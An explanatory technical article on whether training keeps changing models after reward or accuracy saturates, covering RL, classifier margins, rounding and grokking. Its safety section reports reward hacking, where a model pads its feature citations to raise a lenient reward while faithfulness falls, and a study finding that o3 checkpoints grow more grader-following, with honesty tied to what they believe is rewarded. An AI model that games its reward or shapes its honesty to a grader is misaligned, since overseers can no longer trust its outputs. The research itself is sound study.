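# Residual training pressure after rewards saturate in deep learning

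## What happens to training when the reward reaches its maximum

Residual training pressure is any systematic force on a model's weights that remains once the model earns the highest reward its training can give. The weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts in many small steps. A run often has a fixed budget of steps, so it can continue long after the score has stopped rising. These late steps matter to an older argument in AI safety, that strong optimization of an imperfectly stated goal ends in extreme solutions nobody wanted. In deep learning, the training process is itself an optimizer, and it could produce such solutions if it keeps pushing once the model has met the goal. If the push fades or only makes the model more confident, residual pressure would not explain such solutions, and the argument would have to rest on a different mechanism.

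*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of access-control policies, programs that allow or block a request according to ten features such as the user's role and the target domain. One version of the reward checked only whether the explanation contained the right decision word. The model got this right nearly from the start, so the reward stayed at 1.000 and 137 of the 150 training steps carried no learning signal. The paper separately measured faithfulness, which is how accurately each explanation cited the features that determined the decision. Faithfulness went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change smaller than the measurement's uncertainty of ±0.024. The same model reached 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs that rewarded faithfulness directly, so it had plenty of room to improve.

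Judging by the first 150 updates, if the flat run had continued for another thousand, most of them would have done nothing. This is because of how this trainer computes its updates, and a different trainer with the same reward could have kept changing the model.

### The parts of a training step

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve a number. In the simplest case that number is a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and gradient descent moves all the weights a small way in the direction that lowers the loss. Where the loss is flat, the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

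A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a logit, a score with no upper or lower limit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between logits matter. With two options, a probability p corresponds to a gap of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at even odds, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. Supervised training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. This loss approaches zero without reaching it, so training can keep widening the gap between the correct logit and the others even after a classifier gets every training example right.

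Reinforcement learning trains a model using a score, called the reward, instead of a correct answer. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule for turning the heater on or off at each temperature. For a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt, and a rollout is one sampled response.

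Policy-gradient algorithms raise or lower the probability of each rollout in proportion to its advantage, which is roughly its reward minus a baseline. The baseline represents the reward the model was expected to get, so when a model nearly always succeeds, another ordinary success has little effect on training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, samples several rollouts of the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If every rollout scores 1, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. Such zero-variance groups caused the 137 empty steps in the access-control run.

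Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is the average of −log p over the policy's outputs, which is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) tracked entropy through GRPO runs on three model families and found that it fell steadily. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. KL divergence is the average, over the current policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the current probability and the reference probability. Training then maximizes expected reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a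 policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit that reward's errors. Recent work sometimes omits the penalty, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

### From a planning agent to a training process

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky states the argument about extremes concisely in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki article last edited in 2016. He hypothesizes that for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of solutions and looks bizarre to the person who set the goal. For example, if a powerful agent is told to maximize the number of smiling faces, the highest-scoring solution makes each face as small as possible so that more of them fit. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some aspects of a solution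 tends to drive the aspects left free to extreme values.

The part of Yudkowsky's argument most relevant to saturated rewards is that capping an agent's goal doesn't stop it from optimizing. In his example, an agent has to fill a cauldron. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so flooding the workshop scores no higher than filling the cauldron. But the agent can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself and refilling the cauldron again and again. The cap limits the utility of each outcome, but the agent keeps maximizing the probability of reaching it. He argues that it also doesn't help to build an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999, because flooding the workshop meets that threshold too. If any part of the search for plans maximizes something, even a subroutine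 that tries to save disk space, it may tip the choice toward flooding.

The agent in this story has a model of the world, compares imagined plans and picks the one with the higher expected score. For the argument to apply to deep learning without assuming such a planner, gradient descent itself must produce the extreme behavior. Gradient descent doesn't compare imagined plans. It makes local changes to the weights based on rollouts that the model actually produced. For training to lead to the flooded workshop, some rollouts must already overfill the cauldron, those rollouts must earn more on average than the ones that stop at four buckets, and the difference must be large enough to matter relative to everything else that changes the weights. If every rollout earns a reward of 1, the second condition fails. If 99.9% of rollouts succeed, the second condition can still hold, but extreme behavior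 can raise the average reward by at most 0.001.

The access-control experiments offer a small test of this reading. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained against a reward for citing a set of features sufficient to settle the decision. That reward does not penalize irrelevant extra features, and including them often helps. The model began to pad its citations. By the end it cited an average of 7.5 out of ten features in one run and 8.6 in the other, while the reward stood at 0.940 and faithfulness fell to 0.667. This looks much like a move to an extreme, and it happened while more padding could still raise the reward. Under the other reward, which was stuck at 1.000, the choice of features was just as unconstrained, but the number cited did not grow. These are short runs on a small model, but they suggest that a free variable goes to an extreme when doing so can still raise the reward, and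 otherwise mostly stays where it was.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to a different step in the argument. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* holds that reward in policy-gradient training updates behavior, and that the trained model need not adopt reward as a goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The update strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern trash and bins. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but it has not been reinforced for seeking button presses. Turner limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without searching over predicted outcomes. On this view, a model whose reward has saturated keeps the behavior that the reward strengthened, but it need not seek a higher score.

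Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He argued that if a model understands its situation well, a policy of doing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favor the first. Lukas Finnveden added that the two policies nearly always differ a little in practice, since a model that learns from human ratings can usually score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. Turner's essay had already answered that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that goes along with it, such as reaching the goal. The disagreement depends on how often reward and reaching the goal diverge during training. Christiano's argument requires the two policies to earn different rewards, so it no longer applies once both earn full marks on every training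 prompt. If a model becomes a reward-seeker this way, it should do so before its reward reaches the maximum.

Evidence since then has moved the debate somewhat toward Christiano. In his follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner keeps his core claims but concedes he had overlooked that language models begin reinforcement learning already knowing what reward is, so training can reinforce thoughts about it. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) then tested for reward-seeking in checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. Two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of Python code and another authority, such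 as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite; the other set reversed these preferences. The models' tendency to follow the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. In a test of honesty, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

While answering a prompt, such a policy could itself do some of the pushing Yudkowsky describes, with no further change to its weights. This could lead to extreme behavior even if residual pressure were exactly zero.

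### Flat curves and unreachable optima

A reward curve can flatten well below its maximum. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the share of held-out mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model solved as training went on. The best recipe levelled off toward 0.61 out of a possible 1. The paper calls this limit a performance ceiling, but it is a plateau rather than the maximum reward, since computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Training can also plateau because the model's outputs lose variety. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), GRPO stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples because entropy had collapsed, and methods that preserved entropy reached better results.

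The gradient can also vanish when the model fails. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the rewards of the model's own responses to it hardly vary. The bound shrinks with the standard deviation of those rewards raised to the power 2/3 and does not depend on their average. A prompt the model always gets wrong therefore gives as little expected gradient as one it always gets right. The same run can contain both kinds of prompt, in proportions that change during training and that an average reward curve does not show. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) found 443 newly saturated prompts by step 80 of a run whose score on a mathematics competition was still rising.

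A maximum reward does not guarantee that training can reach a point where it stops. Suppose a prompt has one right answer that earns 1, all other answers earn 0, and the policy's probabilities come from softmax. The expected reward is then the probability of the right answer, which no finite logits can make exactly 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that the policy reaches its optimum only "by sending the parameters to infinity". *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves, for a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of actions, that the expected reward rises at every step if the step size is small enough, and that no finite parameters make the gradient zero.

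Gradient updates can therefore still raise the success rate from 99.9% to 99.99%, but slowly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the distance to the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, cutting the remaining shortfall from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 0.001 did. These results also assume exact gradients, whereas in practice a handful of sampled rollouts will usually all be successes at such rates. With a KL penalty, the combined objective has its optimum at finite logits, where the penalty for moving further from the reference model would outweigh the remaining gain in reward.

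### What can change, and what can change it

Training can continue in several ways after the reward saturates. The model may only grow more confident, raising the probability of an answer from 99.9% to 99.99%. Its behavior may also change at equal reward. Lambert's thermostat earns the same reward at 68.5°F and 71°F, so it could drift from one to the other without changing its reward curve. Or the weights may move while the output probabilities stay the same, as when every logit rises by an equal amount. Changes in confidence and behavior are hard to separate when many answers earn full reward, because growing more confident in one answer means producing the others less often.

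*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) contains a possible example of behavior changing while reward stays the same. Over the last 150 steps of a 1,000-step GRPO run, the average reward showed no upward trend, but the share of problems in one category that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 0.78 to 0.81. The paper attributes this to late updates shifting probability between strategies the model already had. The evidence is weak, because the rise was only 0.03 and the reward curve, with only 16 rollouts per batch, was noisy enough to hide a small real improvement.

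Only a few things can still move the weights this late in training. The main objective can still have a slope, as cross-entropy always does and as expected reward does while success is not certain. Terms added to the objective also keep acting regardless of the reward. On a prompt where every advantage is zero, a KL penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model, an entropy bonus still spreads out the policy's probability, and weight decay still shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

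The optimizer is another source of residual training pressure. Adam, the standard choice, divides a running average of recent gradients by a measure of their typical size, so a small gradient can produce a full-sized step. Razin and colleagues point out that this does little for an individual prompt that contributes almost no gradient, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, which other prompts still dominate. In long runs, Adam can harm the policy. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that PPO with Adam lost performance on several simulated-robot tasks when trained for longer, as each update moved the policy further from the previous one, and that limiting the size of the weights prevented the decline. Adam's settings do not always fully explain such a decline. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) reports that changing them to cure a similar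 collapse made the policy learn faster but did not prevent the collapse.

Sampling noise is the last possible source of residual pressure. A trainer estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, and the estimate can be nonzero even when the true gradient is zero. Suppose a policy has two answers that both earn a reward of 1, and the trainer subtracts no baseline. Each update then makes whichever answer the policy sampled more likely. These updates cancel when averaged over all possible samples, but in a single run one answer can get ahead by chance, which makes the policy more likely to sample it again. Subtracting the group's average reward removes this noise completely when every rollout earns the same reward.

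## Classifiers trained on after every example is correct

Take a classifier with two classes and a single training example. Let z be its margin, the amount by which the logit of the right class exceeds the logit of the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss on the example is then log(1 + e^(−z)). The classifier gets the example right as soon as z is above zero, but the loss still has a slope there. If training adjusts z directly, gradient descent with very small steps follows

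dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^z),

where t is the number of steps times the step size. For a run that starts at z = 0, the solution is z + e^z = t + 1. Once z is more than a few units, the exponential dwarfs the other term on the left, so z is close to log t. At t = 1,000 the margin is about 6.9, a probability of 99.9% for the right class. At t = 1,000,000 it is 13.8, or 99.9999%. A margin of 100 would take until t reached about 10^43. The push never stops and the margin has no upper limit, but the push at time t is only about 1/t.

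With one example, all of this only makes the classifier more confident. When the same weights have to fit many examples, the classifier's behavior on other inputs can change too.

### Where the weights head

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens for linear classifiers, which multiply an input x by a weight vector w and choose the class by the sign of the result. They assumed separable data, meaning that some w classifies every training example correctly. From any starting point, and with a small enough step size, gradient descent on the logistic loss then gives

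w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. So the length of w grows without limit while its direction settles down.

The proof uses the fact that each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−margin), so an example with a margin of 10 contributes almost 150 times as much as one with a margin of 15. As all the margins grow, the examples nearest the boundary contribute nearly all of the gradient, and they alone end up determining the direction of the weights.

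Doubling the weight vector w doubles every margin without changing any predictions, but changing its direction can change predictions on inputs outside the training set while training accuracy stays the same. The direction changes very slowly. Its distance from the final direction shrinks like 1/log t, so going from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 only halves it.

If the final separator misclassifies a new example, the loss on that example grows logarithmically with training time, even while the overall error rate falls. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

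| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 | 27.54 |

Soudry and colleagues conclude that further training can help even while the validation loss rises, and that the error rate is the measure to monitor. The table supports this, but nearly all the improvement came while the network was still misclassifying some training examples. After saturation, the network became much more confident but its predictions hardly changed. Over the last 2,000 epochs, the validation error moved by 0.02 of a percentage point, too little to be meaningful, while the validation loss rose by 17%.

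Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theorem from linear models to deep networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is typically the number of layers. Such a network can raise its margin just by scaling up its weights, so they divided the margin by the weight norm to the power L. They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, though such a point need not have the largest possible margin.

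Their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show how weak the training pressure becomes. With a constant step size, the normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10^(−800), far below the smallest positive number that standard double precision can hold. Longer training also made the networks noticeably more robust, meaning that it took a larger change to an image to alter the predicted class.

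### Neural collapse and overconfidence

In image classifiers, late training also reorganizes the last hidden layer, whose activations feed the final linear classifier. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three architectures on seven image datasets well past the point where training accuracy was essentially perfect. The activations for all images of a class converged on the class average. The class averages moved to equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles from one another, and the final layer's weight vectors lined up with them. By the end, the networks in effect chose the class with the nearest average. Papyan, Han and Donoho called these changes neural collapse.

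Test accuracy rose during this phase in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points across all 21. On ImageNet, the hardest dataset, one network gained 2.9 points and the other two lost 1.0 and 2.7. These runs used weight decay and cut the learning rate in steps, so the slope of the cross-entropy loss was not the only influence on training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) later found several settings in which more collapse on the training data was associated with worse results on test data or new tasks. Neural collapse is therefore good evidence that a network's internals keep changing after it classifies every training example correctly, but weak evidence that the changes help.

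Confidence changed more than accuracy did. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the accurate networks of the time were badly overconfident. They attributed this to the continued growth in confidence described above. In a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. Less weight decay also made calibration worse.

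Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling as a remedy, which divides all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. It can't change which class the model predicts. Since it fixed most of the problem on most datasets, the main fault must have been the overall scale of the logits.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that some of the newest and most accurate families were also among the best calibrated, so overconfidence had not worsened with every generation. Architecture seemed to have a large effect on calibration. Within one family, however, models with longer pretraining were more accurate but worse calibrated, as in the older pattern.

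Later theory separates the two effects more cleanly. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that in a model with more parameters than it needs, early-stopped gradient descent is calibrated. Running it to its limit gives poor calibration and unbounded loss on new data, although the error rate may still be as low as possible. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides the loss into a calibration error, which post-processing can remove, and a refinement error, which it can't. Validation loss can therefore rise while the classifier is still getting better at telling the classes apart.

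### When rounding cuts off the gradient

Limited numerical precision can abruptly stop the margin from growing. Standard software computes the probability of the right class as 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin over all the wrong classes combined. In the common 32-bit format, adding a small enough number to 1 gives exactly 1, so past a certain margin the computed probability is exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the gradient on the right class's logit disappears. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts this threshold at a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit and only 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format. The one-parameter classifier would cross 5.5 at about t = 250 and 16.6 at about t = 16 million.

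The Adam optimizer reaches that point much sooner because it rescales small gradients, which cancels most of the exponential weakening. Its steps stay nearly full-sized until the gradient shrinks to about ε, a constant in Adam's denominator (10^(−8) by default).

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) showed in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that the rounding can stop useful learning. They trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113 (clock arithmetic with 113 hours), using only some of the possible pairs of numbers. After the networks had memorized the training pairs, the updates turned toward scaling up the logits. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the updates and this scaling direction reached 0.9. In runs where accuracy on unseen pairs had begun to rise, it stopped rising when rounding set in, which happened earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers.

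Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that points along the current weights and so only scales them. A small transformer learning subtraction then reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs within 400 steps, without the long delay that researchers call grokking. The gradient had already contained a component that led to the general rule, but without this change, growth in confidence first outweighed that component and then rounding removed it.

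Rounding can also create a force that does not come from the training objective. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the logits of all the classes sum to zero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding sets the correct class's gradient to zero but leaves the tiny gradients of the wrong classes in place. The imbalance pushes the average of the final layer's weights and the average activation in opposite directions. Each drift strengthens the other, so both averages can grow exponentially.

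Eventually some example falls back below the threshold and its gradient reappears. By then Adam's running estimate of gradient size has shrunk almost to zero, so the optimizer takes a huge step and the loss can jump to the level of random guessing. In one arithmetic task, Barron and colleagues saw such a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. Rounding error caused the spike, and the same network reached 85% with a version of the loss that avoids it.

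Rounding also affects larger models, though less dramatically. In a language model with 110 million parameters, Liu and colleagues found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each training step had a loss of exactly zero. Many were highly predictable, such as "org" in the web address "example.org". The logits grew more when the loss was computed in 64-bit arithmetic, reaching a mean of 498 after 100,000 steps, compared with 183 in 32-bit arithmetic. They attribute this to the very uneven frequencies of words, which give the output weights a large common component even without rounding. Barron and colleagues consider such extreme margins uncommon in standard large-scale training. Both groups can be right, since the affected tokens made up about 3% of each step.

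### Losses with a finite target

Some other losses stop increasing the margin z once it reaches 1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), has a constant slope while z is below 1 and zero slope above it, so plain gradient descent stops updating a classifier once all its training margins exceed 1. Similarly, GRPO gets no update from a group in which every rollout succeeds. The squared error, (z − 1)², is smallest at z = 1 and pulls the margin back down if it overshoots.

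Label smoothing keeps the cross-entropy loss but sets the target probability below 100%. With two classes and a target of 95%, the margin settles at log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Weight decay leaves the target at 100% and adds a pull toward zero that gets stronger as the weights grow. If the margin z is the only parameter, a penalty of (λ/2)z² stops its growth where 1/(1 + e^z) = λz. The margin is then about 5.2 for λ = 0.001 and 7.2 for λ = 0.0001, so making the penalty ten times weaker raises the margin by only about 2.

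With Adam, the margin at which a classifier stops improving can depend on ε, the small constant Adam adds to the denominator of its update. Barron and colleagues derived that with weight decay the margin levels off near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 at the default ε of 10⁻⁸, and confirmed this on modular addition. Without weight decay, the margins kept growing.

Liu and colleagues found that label smoothing, which gives training a finite target, prevented the spikes caused by rounding but introduced a different instability. The loss surface flattens late in training under ordinary cross-entropy but stays curved with smoothed labels, so steps of the usual size can overshoot.

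### Confidence and behavior on new inputs

The growth in confidence is extreme in that it has no upper limit, but this alone does not make the solution bizarre, as the solutions in Yudkowsky's examples are. The predicted classes of the training examples stay the same, and the boundary between classes approaches a fixed position more and more slowly. That position can still be bad for inputs unlike the training data.

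Suppose a linear classifier has two input features: the object's shape, worth +1 or −1, and the background, worth +2 or −2. In every training picture, both agree with the label. Starting from zero, each gradient step adds twice as much weight to the background as to the shape. On a new picture with the right shape but the wrong background, the shape contributes 1 and the background −4, for a total of −3, compared with 5 for a training picture. The new picture's margin is therefore −0.6 times the training margin, so the classifier gets it wrong from the first step. Further training makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class, from 98.4% when the training margin is 6.9 to 99.97% when it is 13.8.

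Squared error has a finite target, so it would stop this classifier at a training margin of 1. That limits the classifier's certainty, but it would still get the new picture wrong, with a margin of −0.6. This example is relevant to a disagreement about why classifiers rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but fail elsewhere. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that the bias toward large margins makes classifiers rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) replies that networks trained with squared error learn shortcuts too, so the bias can't be the only cause.

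Long training can do more harm when some classes are rare. One remedy is to correct for class frequency in the loss. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) shows that one popular correction of this kind has no effect in the long run for linear classifiers on separable data. With enough training, the classifier converges to the same maximum-margin direction as with ordinary cross-entropy, and it can then fail badly on the rare classes. The correction does work when applied to the model's outputs after training. In this case, residual pressure gradually undoes the correction's effect on the classifier's behavior without changing training accuracy, although theory predicts that this happens only at logarithmic speed.

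Confidence also affects behavior when another part of a system acts on it. Minderer and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier that refers low-confidence images to a physician. If the picture classifier above referred any picture it classified with less than 99% confidence, it would send the misleading picture for review at a training margin of 6.9, but at 13.8 it would give the same wrong answer without review.

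## Weights that keep moving when the loss is flat

A network trained with squared error can hit its targets exactly, and the gradient is then zero. Because most networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, many different weight settings fit the data equally well. These settings usually form a connected surface, and the weights can move along it without changing the loss.

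Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and multiplies its input by u and then by v. If uv should be 1, the loss is L = (uv − 1)². Every point on the curve uv = 1 has zero loss, including (1, 1) and (4, 1/4), but the loss rises more steeply around some of these points than around others. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures this curvature. On the curve, its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is 2(u² + v²). The trace is about 32 at (4, 1/4) and 4 at (1, 1), and no point on the curve is flatter than (1, 1).

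Plain gradient descent that arrives at (4, 1/4) stays there. Now add label noise: at every step, the trainer replaces the target 1 with 1 + ε, where ε is +σ or −σ with equal probability. Write r = uv − 1 − ε for the error against the noisy target and η for the learning rate. A step changes u to u − 2ηvr and v to v − 2ηur. Squaring both and subtracting cancels the terms in r and leaves

(u² − v²) after the step = (1 − 4η²r²) × (u² − v²) before it.

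The noise averages to zero, but r² is never negative, so errors in either direction shrink the difference between u² and v². The loss keeps bringing uv back to 1, and the weights move from (4, 1/4) toward (1, 1). With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the difference takes roughly 250,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value. Halving the learning rate makes this take four times as many steps.

Weight decay moves the weights to the same place. A penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²) shrinks the difference like e^(−2λt), where t is again the number of steps times the learning rate η. With λ = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the difference falls to 37% of its initial value in 50,000 steps. The final product is 0.9995 because the penalty also keeps it slightly below the target.

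The model's output depends only on uv, so neither force changes its behavior on any input, apart from small fluctuations caused by the noise. In larger networks, these forces may change behavior on inputs outside the training data.

### How noise without a direction causes drift

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved the first general result of this kind. They assumed squared loss and fresh, independent label noise at every step. Under these assumptions, the only solutions with zero training error where training settles are local minima of the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the two-weight model, with an input of 1, this quantity is u² + v². The proof is local. It covers about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move a distance of order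 η^0.4, which shrinks to zero with the learning rate η.

Their experiments ran for longer. In one, a model had to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error fell to zero quickly with or without label noise. Test error stayed high unless there was label noise, in which case it also went to zero, but over a time proportional to 1/η².

In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) followed the drift over longer distances by chaining many local arguments. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. They proved that SGD with label noise gets close to a point where the training loss plus a curvature penalty has almost no slope. For small learning rates, the penalty is a quarter of the Hessian's trace multiplied by ησ²/B, where η is the learning rate,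 σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. At a fixed batch size, SGD gets close to such a point in at most about η^(−2.5) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Random batch selection also adds noise, but unlike label noise, it disappears at a solution that fits every example exactly. Each example's gradient is zero there, so every batch gives a zero gradient and ordinary SGD leaves the weights unchanged.

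Damian and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, without weight decay. They started from two sets of weights that classified every training image correctly but reached only 76% and 48% accuracy on test images. They then trained from each set, randomly flipping labels with probability 0.2. The network that started at 76% matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights, and the one that started at 48% came within one percentage point of it. Test accuracy rose as the trace fell. Some of the movement may not have been drift, though, because the runs used cross-entropy. Label flips give that loss a finite best margin, much as label smoothing does, so the network was also adjusting to a changed objective.

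*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) gave a theory that allows any pattern of noise and covers the full η^(−2) steps over which the drift becomes substantial, where η is the learning rate. In this account, noise pushes the weights off the surface of solutions and the loss gradient pulls them back, so they fluctuate around it at a distance of order √η. Because the curvature varies from place to place, the average pull has a small component along the surface. This component moves the weights by only about η² per step, but nothing opposes it, so the movement accumulates. At a learning rate of 0.001, a substantial move takes on the order of a million steps.

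How the weights move depends on the pattern of the noise. In the limit of small learning rates, Li and colleagues found that label noise produces pure drift toward a lower trace. Noise of equal strength in all directions also makes the weights wander randomly along the surface. With other patterns, the weights may never settle. For example, Damian and colleagues constructed a case where ordinary minibatch SGD cycles forever.

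### Grokking and weight decay

A three-weight model in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) is about the simplest case in which drift changes behavior. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and trains on one example, the inputs (1, 1, 1) with the answer 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit it perfectly. On the inputs (2, 1, 0), the weights (3, 0, 0) produce 6, while (1, 1, 1) produce the correct sum, 3. With weight decay, the model first reaches the plane of perfect fits and then moves straight to (1, 1, 1), the shortest weight vector on it, where it adds any three inputs correctly.

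But if the intended rule had been "three times the first number", the same drift would have made a correct model wrong. Both rules fit the training example, so a small penalty on the weights determines which one the model ends up with. The subroutine that saves disk space has the same role in Yudkowsky's cauldron example.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known case of a network whose outputs on unseen inputs change late in training. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97, with each number represented as an unrelated symbol. The network got nearly all of these entries right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until step 100,000 and became almost perfect only near step 1,000,000.

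This run used Adam without weight decay, a common explanation for grokking. The loss still had a slope, so growing margins could keep changing the network. In a separate comparison, on the task of combining permutations of five objects with a budget of 100,000 steps, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. Decay toward the initial weights instead of zero also helped, but less, so Power and colleagues concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

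Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyzed the role of weight decay. When the decay coefficient λ is small, training first behaves as if there were no decay and reaches a surface of solutions. At around time 1/λ, the weights begin to move along that surface in the direction that shrinks them fastest. The theorem excludes classifiers that can separate their training data, because their weights grow without limit and never reach such a surface.

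They illustrated it by filling in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. By time 1 the training loss was close to zero, but the completed matrix's rank was too high and its hidden entries were wrong. By about time 10,000 the excess rank had decayed and the matrix matched the true one. The theorem guarantees only smaller weights. Smaller weights improved the predictions here because they favor low rank and the true matrix had low rank.

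Boursier and colleagues accept that classifiers can grok without weight decay, although later and less sharply than with it. They know of no such case in regression, but the matrix experiment by Blanc and colleagues looks like one, with label noise in place of weight decay.

Weight size also matters outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used an account of grokking based on weight norm to induce it in image, language and molecular tasks and to eliminate it in arithmetic. The drift also occurs with several optimizers. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves that SGD, AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) and two newer optimizers, Muon and Lion, all shrink the weights by a fixed fraction per step, while the task's gradients add at most a bounded amount of growth.

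### What the optimizer does after the gradients stop

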